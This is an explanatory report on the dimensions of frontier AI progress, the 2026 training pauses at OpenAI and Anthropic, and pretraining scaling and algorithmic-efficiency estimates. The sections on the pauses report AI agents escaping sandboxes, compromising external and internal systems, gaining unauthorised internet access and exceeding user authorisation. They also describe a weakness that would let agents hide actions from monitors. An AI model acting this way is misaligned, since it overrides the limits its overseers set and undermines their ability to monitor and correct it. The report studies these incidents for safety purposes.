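# What a slowdown of frontier AI could pause: pretraining, post-training, inference compute, scaffolding and self-improvement

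## In what separate ways do AI systems get better?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build to write text, program computers and carry out tasks with little supervision. Each model is a large neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Training adjusts the strengths of these connections, which are called "weights". A company can also make its systems more capable without changing the weights, so a pause on training does not automatically stop progress.

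We can divide AI progress into five dimensions: pretraining, post-training, inference compute, scaffolding and self-improvement. More and better chips help with all of them. The differences are easiest to see by following a single model through its life cycle.

### From raw data to a working agent

A company that wants a model to find and repair faults in software might start by collecting text and code from across the internet. Its staff remove duplicates and harmful material, then convert the rest into a form a network can learn from. During pretraining, the network predicts what comes next in each passage, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly when a prediction is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of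 specialised chips. The money goes on those chips, electricity and data. The developer decides when to start and stop, although some developers rent their chips, and a cloud provider could in principle refuse to supply them. The result is a "base model", which has learned a great deal about code but is bad at following instructions. Given a bug report, it may write another bug report instead of fixing the bug.

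Post-training turns the base model into something useful. In supervised fine-tuning, the model is trained on worked examples, such as bugs that human programmers have already fixed. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks without being given worked answers, receives a score for each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Human raters can supply the scores, but automatic tests can do so when a computer can check the work. Developers package these tasks and tests into training environments. One environment for the bug-fixing model might hold several hundred small programs, each with a planted bug and tests that pass only once the bug is fixed.

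The *International AI Safety Report* describes post-training as moderately compute-intensive and very labour-intensive, though synthetic data is reducing the labour needed. The developer controls this stage as long as it keeps the weights private. Developers alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification, so results arrive in rounds. They can also further fine-tune a model that customers already use, without repeating pretraining.

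The remaining methods can leave the model's weights unchanged. Every answer requires computing, and using more of this inference compute often produces a better one. One way to use it is a "chain of thought", in which the model writes out intermediate steps before giving its final answer. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system that answered immediately proposed a sugar cube. A reasoning system checked a pencil, a candle and coffee beans against the clues, and settled on the coffee bean. Another way is to generate many candidate answers and pick the best, which is easy for software repairs because the candidates can be compared by running tests.

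Inference compute requires spending on chip time and electricity for every question. The user often chooses how much to spend, within limits set by the developer and the price, and sees the benefit within minutes or hours. Inference compute is not fully separate from post-training, because a model has to learn in training how to reason at length. This is one of several ways in which the dimensions affect one another.

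A model by itself only produces output such as text. To repair a real program, it also needs a way to open files, edit them and see the results. Scaffolding is the software that provides this. It passes the bug report to the model, makes the edit the model proposes, runs the tests, returns any error message and prompts the model for the next step. Engineers can also add a memory, a web browser or more copies of the model to check the work. A system that pursues a goal in this way is called an AI agent. The distinction between model and system also applies to everyday products. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters.

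Scaffolding mainly takes engineers' time, plus any extra inference the loop uses, and an improvement shows as soon as the new code runs. Writing it requires access to the model but not a data centre. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) concluded that because such techniques are cheap, a wide range of people could push a frontier model beyond what its developer had seen it do. Their category of "post-training enhancements" includes fine-tuning as well as prompts, tools, scaffolding and the choice among candidate answers. It is better to separate these when thinking about pauses, because a developer can quickly stop its own fine-tuning but would find it harder to stop its customers from writing software.

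Finally, the company uses the finished agent to help develop the next model. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, counts any use of AI that speeds up AI research and development as automation of that research. It divides the work roughly by job. Research engineers write the code for experiments, watch runs for crashes, fix bugs and build training environments. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain odd results and decide which ideas to test with scarce chips. IFP, a Washington think tank, similarly distinguishes software engineering from "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth trying.

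Self-improvement in this sense is a matter of degree. One participant in the workshop had used his company's internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments for future models, far more than he could have made alone, though he was still in charge. The most extreme form is what Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic says it has not reached that point. Self-improvement takes computing power, both to run the AI researchers and to run the experiments they propose, and the time of the people who direct and check them. The developer controls all of this, largely out of public view. Fixing a line of training code may help the same day, but the larger gains come only after the next model has been trained.

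| Dimension | Main inputs | Who controls it | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Chips, electricity, data | The developer; a cloud provider where the chips are rented | A company trains a new base model on text from the internet |
| Post-training | Skilled labour, training environments, some chips | The developer; anyone, once the weights are public | A chatbot learns to answer a question instead of adding more questions |
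| Inference compute | Chip time and electricity for each answer | The user, within the developer's limits | Someone picks the "think longer" setting for a hard sum |
| Scaffolding | Engineers' time | Anyone with access to the model | A programming assistant gains the ability to run the code it writes |
| Self-improvement | Chips for experiments and AI researchers, staff time | The developer | An engineer has the current model write tests for the next one |

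### Research compute, algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

A developer uses its chips to serve customers and to help make better models. Research compute is all the compute for the second purpose, including experiments, automated researchers and final training runs. The literature usually calls it "R&D compute", but definitions vary. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) counts training and experiments but not inference. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also counts running AIs that do research. The wider definition makes more sense once a developer's own models do a good part of the research, because under the narrower one a company could appear to have cut back by moving chips from experiments to AI researchers.

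Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from each unit of training compute. If a new training method reaches last year's performance with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer that triples its training compute and doubles its algorithmic efficiency has six times the effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues treat a model's capability as a function of effective compute alone.

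It is tempting to think of algorithmic efficiency as a sixth activity with its own off switch. It is really a result, and most of what produces it is experiments. Whitfill and colleagues borrow a standard equation from the economics of ideas to describe the process. Write A for algorithmic efficiency and E for the computing spent on experiments. The proportional growth of A is then

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

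where λ and β are positive constants. More experimental computing means faster growth. A higher level of A means slower growth for the same E, because the easy ideas have gone. The equation has no term for researchers, human or artificial, an assumption that Whitfill and colleagues admit is contestable and relax in an appendix. On either version, anyone who wants to slow the growth of A has to act on its inputs.

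Lessons from experiments carry over to later work. A better pretraining recipe makes every later run more productive, and similar work improves post-training and reduces the compute needed to generate answers. The blogger felipecalerof therefore argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that a limit on training runs does not directly control the speed of algorithmic progress, and prefers limits on all research compute. A little progress would continue even under such limits. AI Futures Project considers a rule requiring companies to spend all their computing on outside customers, and concedes that human engineers would keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently.

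Effective compute is a convenient but rough measure, because some improvements are hard to express as an amount of training compute. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by modifying GPT-3.5 to hold an informative conversation and adding a simple interface. ChatGPT was plainly more useful than GPT-3.5, but nobody can say with confidence how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. Davidson and colleagues attempt such conversions with a "compute-equivalent gain". They estimate how much training compute a model without some enhancement would need to match the enhanced model on a given test, then divide by the compute the enhanced model used. A gain of five means the enhancement helped as much on that test as five times the training compute would have. The gain can differ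 between tests, because a model that has learned to use a calculator may be much better at arithmetic but no better at history, whereas more pretraining tends to help with most things at once.

### What it can mean to pause a dimension

"Pausing" a dimension can mean stopping the activity, holding it at its present level, or delaying its next step. The pauses of 2026 differed in which of these forms they took and in which dimension they affected.

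Pretraining can be stopped, held below a ceiling or delayed. A stop means that no frontier run takes place. The AI Futures Project rule that sends all computing to customers would have this effect, since it leaves no chips for training. A hold allows runs up to a ceiling. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* recounts that the 2023 open letter asked laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Work on weaker systems could continue. A delay moves the start date of a run but does not itself limit the run's size. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

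The effect of a hold depends on whether it limits training compute or capability. If regulators cap the size of training runs, algorithmic efficiency keeps rising, so effective compute rises too and each new model can be better than the last. To cap capability instead, which is closer to what the 2023 letter asked for, regulators would have to lower the permitted size of runs as methods improved. Someone would also have to measure capability reliably, which is harder than counting chips.

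Self-improvement is well suited to delay. Under a waiting period, a developer can finish a model but must wait a set time before using it to make later models more capable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a voluntary version in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The mathematician Häggström (2026) quotes the terms in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*: for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on improving the capabilities of future models. He considers these terms absurdly weak. AI Futures Project suggests a wait of perhaps nine months. Under both versions, developers can keep using older models for the research. Scaffolding fits none of the three meanings well, because so many people outside the developer write it.

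"Pacing", the word the industry adopted in 2026, is looser than any of these. AI Futures Project uses it to mean moderating when AIs above a given capability level arrive. IFP complains that the term is vague and could cover many different measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the first of his two essays, Amodei (2026) wanted capabilities to improve more slowly but added that "progress will still seem fast", and he said outright that he did not mean a halt to training. Daniel Eth, an AI safety writer quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to declining to bolt a rocket engine onto the car. According to felipecalerof, the two lie on one scale of braking force, and a sensible policy might move between them.

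### Development and release

All five dimensions concern how capable a system becomes, not who gets to use it. Developers can deploy a system internally, for their own staff, or externally, for customers. They can also release the underlying model, either by keeping the weights on the company's machines and letting outsiders send requests (a closed-weight release) or by publishing the weights for anyone to download (an open-weight release).

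A pause on release therefore may not slow development. Toner and colleagues found that frontier companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them to the public. If such a company postpones a launch, its researchers can still use the new model, and the chips that would have served it to customers are free for other uses. IFP worries about this gap between internal and public models mainly because it concentrates power in the company. AI Futures Project expects that a long waiting period would reverse the order, so that the public would be using a model before its developer could use it for AI research.

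Holding back a release slows some outside work. Engineers elsewhere cannot build scaffolding for the model, and rival developers cannot train weaker models on its outputs, a technique called "distillation". An open-weight release also lets anyone with suitable chips post-train the model or give it more inference compute. The developer cannot recall the copies, so a pause it announces afterwards covers only its own work.

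## What did the pauses of 2026 stop, and what went on?

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted or postponed several parts of their development work. Most of these pauses affected reinforcement learning, and one delayed a pretraining run. Neither company reported stopping all of its research, and both launched more capable models in September.

### OpenAI's summer pause

In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running untrusted code) and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Containers are isolated workspaces where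 a model can run the code it writes. Without them, a model has nowhere safe to test its code, so it cannot easily practise programming tasks.

OpenAI also stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of executing code, then reviewed its workloads one at a time to decide which could restart. OpenAI described these steps in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) and said they had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

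OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier, smaller pause, which affected the use of one model inside the company. OpenAI had let some staff use a model trained for long-running tasks, and it suspended access after seeing kinds of failure that its tests had missed.

On 7 August OpenAI gave another reason to slow down. It had preliminary evidence that Astra, its next flagship model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that OpenAI staff had told a security conference that week that the company was slowing its testing while it upgraded security. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused only portions of the work on Astra and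 still intended to release the model.

According to the statement of 18 August, OpenAI had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many Astra workloads remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure computers, starting with safety and alignment work. Mia Glaese, who leads alignment work at OpenAI, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", Forkast reported. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, but its *Path to Astra* (2026), published four days later, said the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

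The dates are approximate. OpenAI said the two-week halt came after the Hugging Face incident but did not give its first or last day. It wrote about the halt in the past tense on 18 August, so the halt was probably over by then. The length of the hold on the largest run is also uncertain. It was 39 days if the hold began with the shutdown of 20 July. It is unclear whether the run had begun before the hold, because OpenAI called the run "planned" in August but said in September that it had "restarted" it.

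Much other work continued during the pauses. OpenAI reported no halt to pretraining, and it used smaller training runs to check its new safeguards while the largest one was paused. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached its highest recorded level in mid-August, while the largest run was still on hold. The median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on computing for AI agents, and those at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The experiment count does not measure the size of the experiments, and researchers may have run many small ones because the largest run was unavailable. Still, a general stop to AI-assisted research seems unlikely given these figures.

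One of the new safeguards may slow OpenAI for longer than the halt did. The company now requires automated monitoring of reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous flagship. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference being monitored. With a fixed number of chips, every 100 units of compute would then split into about 83 for the original work and 17 for monitoring. Over a year, the original work would lose the equivalent of nearly nine weeks. The estimate is rough, since the overhead varies a lot between workloads and OpenAI may find methods that use less compute, but at that rate a permanent safety requirement could delay work more than a short pause.

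### Eleven days in September

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, probably by mistake. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that reinforcement learning and internal inference of frontier models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

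OpenAI's September pause covered more of its work than the summer halt of reinforcement learning. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI said it would stop "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The wording is ambiguous. If "with tool-use" applies to training as well as inference, pretraining could have continued, because predicting text does not require tools. OpenAI's October account fits this reading, since it lists only reinforcement learning and internal inference as having restarted.

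When OpenAI halted internal inference, its researchers largely lost access to its best models. Of all the pauses of 2026, this one came closest to stopping AI from working on the next model, although researchers could presumably still use weaker models. Customers were probably unaffected, because OpenAI mentioned only internal use.

Some agents kept working on security. OpenAI had teams of them try to break out of its research environments, and they found ways to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. The company said it had fixed these weaknesses before training resumed. It also barred internet access for frontier training and kept that restriction after the pause ended.

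At the end of September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what users had authorised. OpenAI still has the base model and can post-train it further to try to make it behave better.

### Anthropic's two pauses

Anthropic's summer pause resembled OpenAI's but was narrower. Its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking tests. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) points out that they did not technically escape a sandbox, because an error had left them with internet access. One model, Mythos 5, held on to its initial belief that it was in a simulation, which Anthropic called "motivated reasoning".

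Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped external hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its in-house tests. For several weeks, it also removed its unreleased models from the riskier reinforcement learning environments. The company did not report pausing pretraining or lower-risk training environments. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the time the public learned of the pause at the start of September.

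Outsiders therefore heard late about both companies' summer pauses, which were responses to incidents. Roon, a popular AI commentator whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, wondered whether the pauses were a success for the industry's open letter on pacing the frontier. He added that next time companies should act "proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events", according to Fortune (2026).

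Anthropic's second pause, which postponed its next pretraining run from November to January, was meant to be of this kind. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei announced the pause on 30 November and said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. January is a target, and Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety, according to Teknófilo's Spanish article *Anthropic retrasa el entrenamiento de su próxima IA para mejorar su seguridad*.

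Teknófilo adds that smaller experiments inside Anthropic continue during the delay. Mathur explains in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is also revising its training environments and pretraining data. Anthropic now assesses whether a significant algorithmic advance is safe, and whether the resulting model could be monitored, before using the advance in training. This extra check could slow gains in algorithmic efficiency a little. Amodei paired the delay with his 14-day waiting period.

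The table compares the pauses across the five dimensions. "No halt reported" means only that the company announced no halt, so work may still have slowed or stopped.

| Pause | Pretraining | Post-training | Inference compute | Scaffolding | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to August | No halt reported | Reinforcement learning on models for deployment stopped for two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | Research use with code execution or internet tools stopped, then restarted case by case | No halt reported | Some research workloads stopped; experiments per researcher at a record in mid-August |
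| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Unclear; probably continued | Reinforcement learning on the most capable models stopped | Internal use of the most capable models stopped | No halt reported | Work by the most capable models largely stopped |
| OpenAI, shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Not affected | Not affected | Public access to this model withheld | Outsiders could not build on this model | Not affected |
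| Anthropic, summer | No halt reported | Higher-risk training environments stopped for several weeks | Some hacking tests stopped | No halt reported | No halt reported |
| Anthropic, November to January | Next model delayed by at least six weeks | No halt reported; training environments under revision | No halt reported | No halt reported | Smaller experiments continued; 14-day wait for new models |

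Neither company reported halting work on scaffolding (agent software), though OpenAI did restrict the tools its models could use inside the company.

### What the companies released meanwhile

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after saying it had paused parts of the work on it. The company said Astra came from its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips most used for AI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The summer pause was unlikely to prevent the release, because OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that the larger reinforcement learning runs it held back were for future versions of the model. If the pause slowed progress, the effect would appear in those versions.

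Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, during OpenAI's second halt. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* contrasts the launch with Amodei's call for the industry to slow the release of new capabilities. Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training, but 9to5Google reported that access was restricted at first.

A company can also limit access to a new model without withholding it entirely. In June Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its model with the strongest hacking skills, and an executive told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that launch. OpenAI planned to let only a small group of testers use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first.

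Companies release models weeks or months after most of the training is done, so a pause in August or September would show up mainly as fewer releases later. A run of launches is therefore poor evidence that a training pause was fake, and we can't use these launches to measure how much progress the pauses prevented.

### Were the delays real?

The sharpest doubts concern Anthropic's pretraining delay, and were raised by a commenter called Archimedes under the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Archimedes suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend its time and computing on post-training them, as it would have done anyway. Developers do not pretrain flagship models back to back, so an outsider could not distinguish a deliberate six-week pause from a normal gap of the same length.

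This doubt combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that Anthropic never really moved the start date. Outsiders can't test this because the original schedule is not public. Nor can they tell when OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run would have started without the hold. The second claim is that the chips freed by the delay went to post-training. That could be true even if Anthropic delayed in good faith. Chips are expensive and its other research continued, so it would be surprising if Anthropic had left them idle.

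The best evidence on the start date is Anthropic's share prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a Reuters story, the company disclosed in the prospectus that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier base model for more than a month to guard against theft of its weights and intellectual property. It also disclosed the summer pause of higher-risk training environments. False statements are riskier in a prospectus than in an essay. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) explains that investors can sue over material ones, and that staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, can ask a company to substantiate its claims during their review.

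The timing also helps Anthropic's case. The prospectus became public on 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay. If the disclosure was in that version, the company reported a delay before the planned November start. However, the prospectus describes a delay of more than a month and gives theft as a reason, while Amodei said at least six weeks and added alignment as a reason. Both probably refer to the same run, but NDTV's report does not give the run's original date.

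The prospectus gives much less information about how Anthropic used its computing power. Anthropic could have postponed one run and moved every chip to post-training, and what it told investors would still have been true.

The staff moves are more relevant. Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical employees, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. In November it began moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. Post-training is labour-intensive, so a company that only wanted to shift effort from pretraining to post-training would have little reason to take people off reinforcement learning. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on the LessWrong post, pointed to these transfers as a sign that the announcement was more than a delay. They make a simple shift to post-training less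 likely, but they do not prove that post-training slowed, since the remaining staff had AI agents to help them and possibly more chips.

Other replies appeal to Anthropic's reputation. Jacob Young, also commenting on LessWrong, expected that someone inside the company would blow the whistle if it used the announcement as cover for racing ahead. A commenter called Afterimage argued that a mostly fake pause would throw away trust for very minor gains. These are reasonable arguments against an outright lie, but they are weaker against a delay that was both sincere and convenient, because an employee would have nothing scandalous to reveal.

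Anthropic's commercial plans give some grounds for suspicion. After a close reading of its prospectus, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company would not pace the frontier on its own, apart from accepting embedded evaluators, and that its core business plan was to have AI improve AI. By his account, Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. A company with that plan has a strong reason to keep its research going while a pretraining run waits. But Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, so it treated pauses as harmful to its business. In December, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts its own interests, sometimes does not, and is sometimes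 forced to act by pressures outsiders cannot easily see.

OpenAI's motive for its pauses is less in doubt, because the company had embarrassing incidents to deal with, but outsiders have only partly checked its account. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI risks, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A security review also does not establish which training runs stopped or what replaced them.

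Anthropic probably did postpone its pretraining run, and it probably used much of the freed computing power for other development work. Better evidence would have to come from inside the company. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. If these evaluators can see old training schedules and records of chip use, they could check when the run was originally due to start and how Anthropic used the chips in the meantime.

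## If pretraining stopped growing, how much progress would stop with it?

If developers kept pretraining new models but stopped making the runs bigger, training methods and data would still get better. Common estimates imply that AI would then keep improving at about 40 to 53 per cent of its present rate. The real figure may well be lower, because some better methods help mainly in larger runs.

### What a bigger run buys

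The size of a pretraining run depends on two numbers. One is N, the number of parameters, which are the adjustable weights of the network. The other is D, the number of tokens the network reads, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the network makes its prediction, and about four more when the training algorithm works out how to correct the weights. The compute C for the whole run is therefore

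C ≈ 6ND

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations if the model is "dense", meaning it uses every parameter on every token. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second at best. If training uses a third of that capacity, 100,000 of these chips would take about six weeks, and at $2 per chip-hour the run would cost around $200 million. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, which sends each token through only part of the network. For these models, N counts only the parameters used for each token.

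Developers track training by the "loss", a measure of how badly the network predicts the next token. It falls in a regular way as N and D grow:

L ≈ L₀ + a/N^p + b/D^q

L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The second term is the penalty for using a network that is too small, and the third is the penalty for training it on too little data. Researchers find the constants a, b, p and q by fitting the formula to test runs. Both penalties shrink as power laws, and enlarging only the network leaves the data penalty unchanged, so a developer that does this soon gains little.

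The returns also diminish when N and D grow together. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites exponents for loss against compute of about 0.09 to 0.15. At those values, ten times the compute removes only 19 to 30 per cent of the loss above L₀. Capability holds up better than loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's overall test performance rises by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in training compute.

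These formulas have changed since researchers first proposed them. In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan advised developers to put most extra compute into larger networks and little into more data. Two years later a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann concluded that N and D should grow in equal proportion, and trained a model, Chinchilla, to demonstrate it. Later work traced the disagreement to flaws in the OpenAI experiments, which had used small models and left some parameters out of the count. The example above uses 20 tokens per parameter, which is close to Chinchilla's ratio.

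Few developers now follow that recipe closely. It gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller network trained on far more text takes less compute to run. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, say that developers train frontier models up to 100 times past the Chinchilla point for this reason. These models therefore need more text than the early scaling laws suggested.

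### Will the text run out?

Patel and Han tested how much of the progress in pretraining came from better text. They took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models using combinations of the two, and compared the results on ten fairly easy tests. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, while better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. In 2019 the standard public collection held only about nine billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. By 2025 the collections drew on the whole web, and classifiers selected the text that made models better.

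The experiment used about one ten-millionth of the compute of the trillion-parameter example, and the balance may differ at the frontier. A small network has little capacity, so removing junk from its training data helps it a lot. A large network can absorb the junk, and strict filtering can hurt it by leaving so little text that training repeats the same passages dozens of times. Patel and Han also think their numbers understate the contribution of model research, because much of it went into making huge runs possible without crashes.

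Most of the collections in the experiment are selections from the same crawl of the web, and there is a limit to how much developers can improve a fixed stock of text. They already supplement it with synthetic data, which is text that other models write. Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic data can extend a collection without harming the model. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that shortages of data would slow AI progress without stopping it from accelerating. If text does become the tightest constraint, pretraining will slow down even without a pause, so a pause would stop less than it appears to.

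### Most research compute goes elsewhere

Freezing the size of final training runs would not affect most of a developer's chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending from figures the company had shown investors. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on running models for users and about $5 billion on research compute. The final training runs for its released models cost roughly $500 million, or a tenth of the research compute spending. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released.

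GPT-4.5 accounts for most of that $500 million, and Epoch AI had to estimate its cost from the number of chips, the length of the run and the price per hour. Multiplying the low estimates gives about $130 million, and multiplying the high ones gives nearly $1.2 billion. The true share could plausibly be 5 or 20 per cent.

Two Chinese developers have since gone public and disclosed their research spending in the process. Denain and Wu (2026) use these disclosures in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* to estimate that final runs took 12.3 per cent of research compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of operations is probably higher than their share of spending. The OpenAI figure also predates the company's record-sized run for GPT-6 Astra.

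If final runs take a tenth of research compute, a developer that stopped them could increase the compute for its other research by only about a ninth. Because their share is small, final runs could also grow by taking more of the available compute. Epoch AI estimates that this could let developers keep multiplying training compute by five each year for another one or two years, even if construction delays slow the supply of chips.

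Final training runs do not always grow, though. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to new post-training methods, which had become a much cheaper way to improve a model. In its illustration, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, a model with only $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training could match GPT-4.5's performance. OpenAI could have applied the methods to GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, training tasks and time, while rivals were beating it at coding. OpenAI's total spending on research compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

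GPT-4.5 showed that more pretraining still improved models as much as expected, but had become an expensive way to improve them. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* compares GPT-4.5 with a trend drawn from eight Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024. It finds that GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 by at least as much as the trend would predict from a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. But in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

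### How fast do training methods improve?

If pretraining runs stopped growing, progress would depend on algorithmic efficiency. Researchers estimate gains in efficiency by how much less compute each year's models need to match an earlier level of performance. Most estimates include gains from better data as well as better algorithms.

The best-known figure comes from a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. It fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about 3 each year. Whitfill and colleagues get about 3.5 from their model of time horizons. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two similar estimates, Amodei's guess of 4 and a figure of 3 based on the falling price of using open models.

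The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the 2024 paper assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given moment. Its lead author now calls this assumption clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which adds that the true rate could be much faster or slower. The 95 per cent confidence interval, recalculated with newer data, runs from 1.5 to 64.

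Ho and colleagues later tried a different method. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, so that they could compare models with no benchmarks in common. They then used three families of Llama models to estimate how much extra compute improved capability, because Meta had used the same recipe at several sizes within each family. They attributed the improvement in frontier models that compute could not explain to better methods. Their central estimate is that efficiency multiplies by 6 each year. The estimate varies from 4 to 20 depending on which Llama family they use, and statistical error widens the range to between 1 and 50.

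*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025) gives much higher estimates. Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly the training compute needed to reach a level of capability falls after some model first reaches it. For each of a dozen levels, Scher drew a line through the models that set a new record for low training compute between 2023 and 2025. The median line fell by a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average came to about 60.

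A commenter objected that the result depended on two models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers had spent unusually heavily. When Scher removed both, the average dropped to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The commenter withdrew that objection but still distrusted a method whose results for single levels ranged from about 2 to 30,000. Scher's overall guess is 20, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

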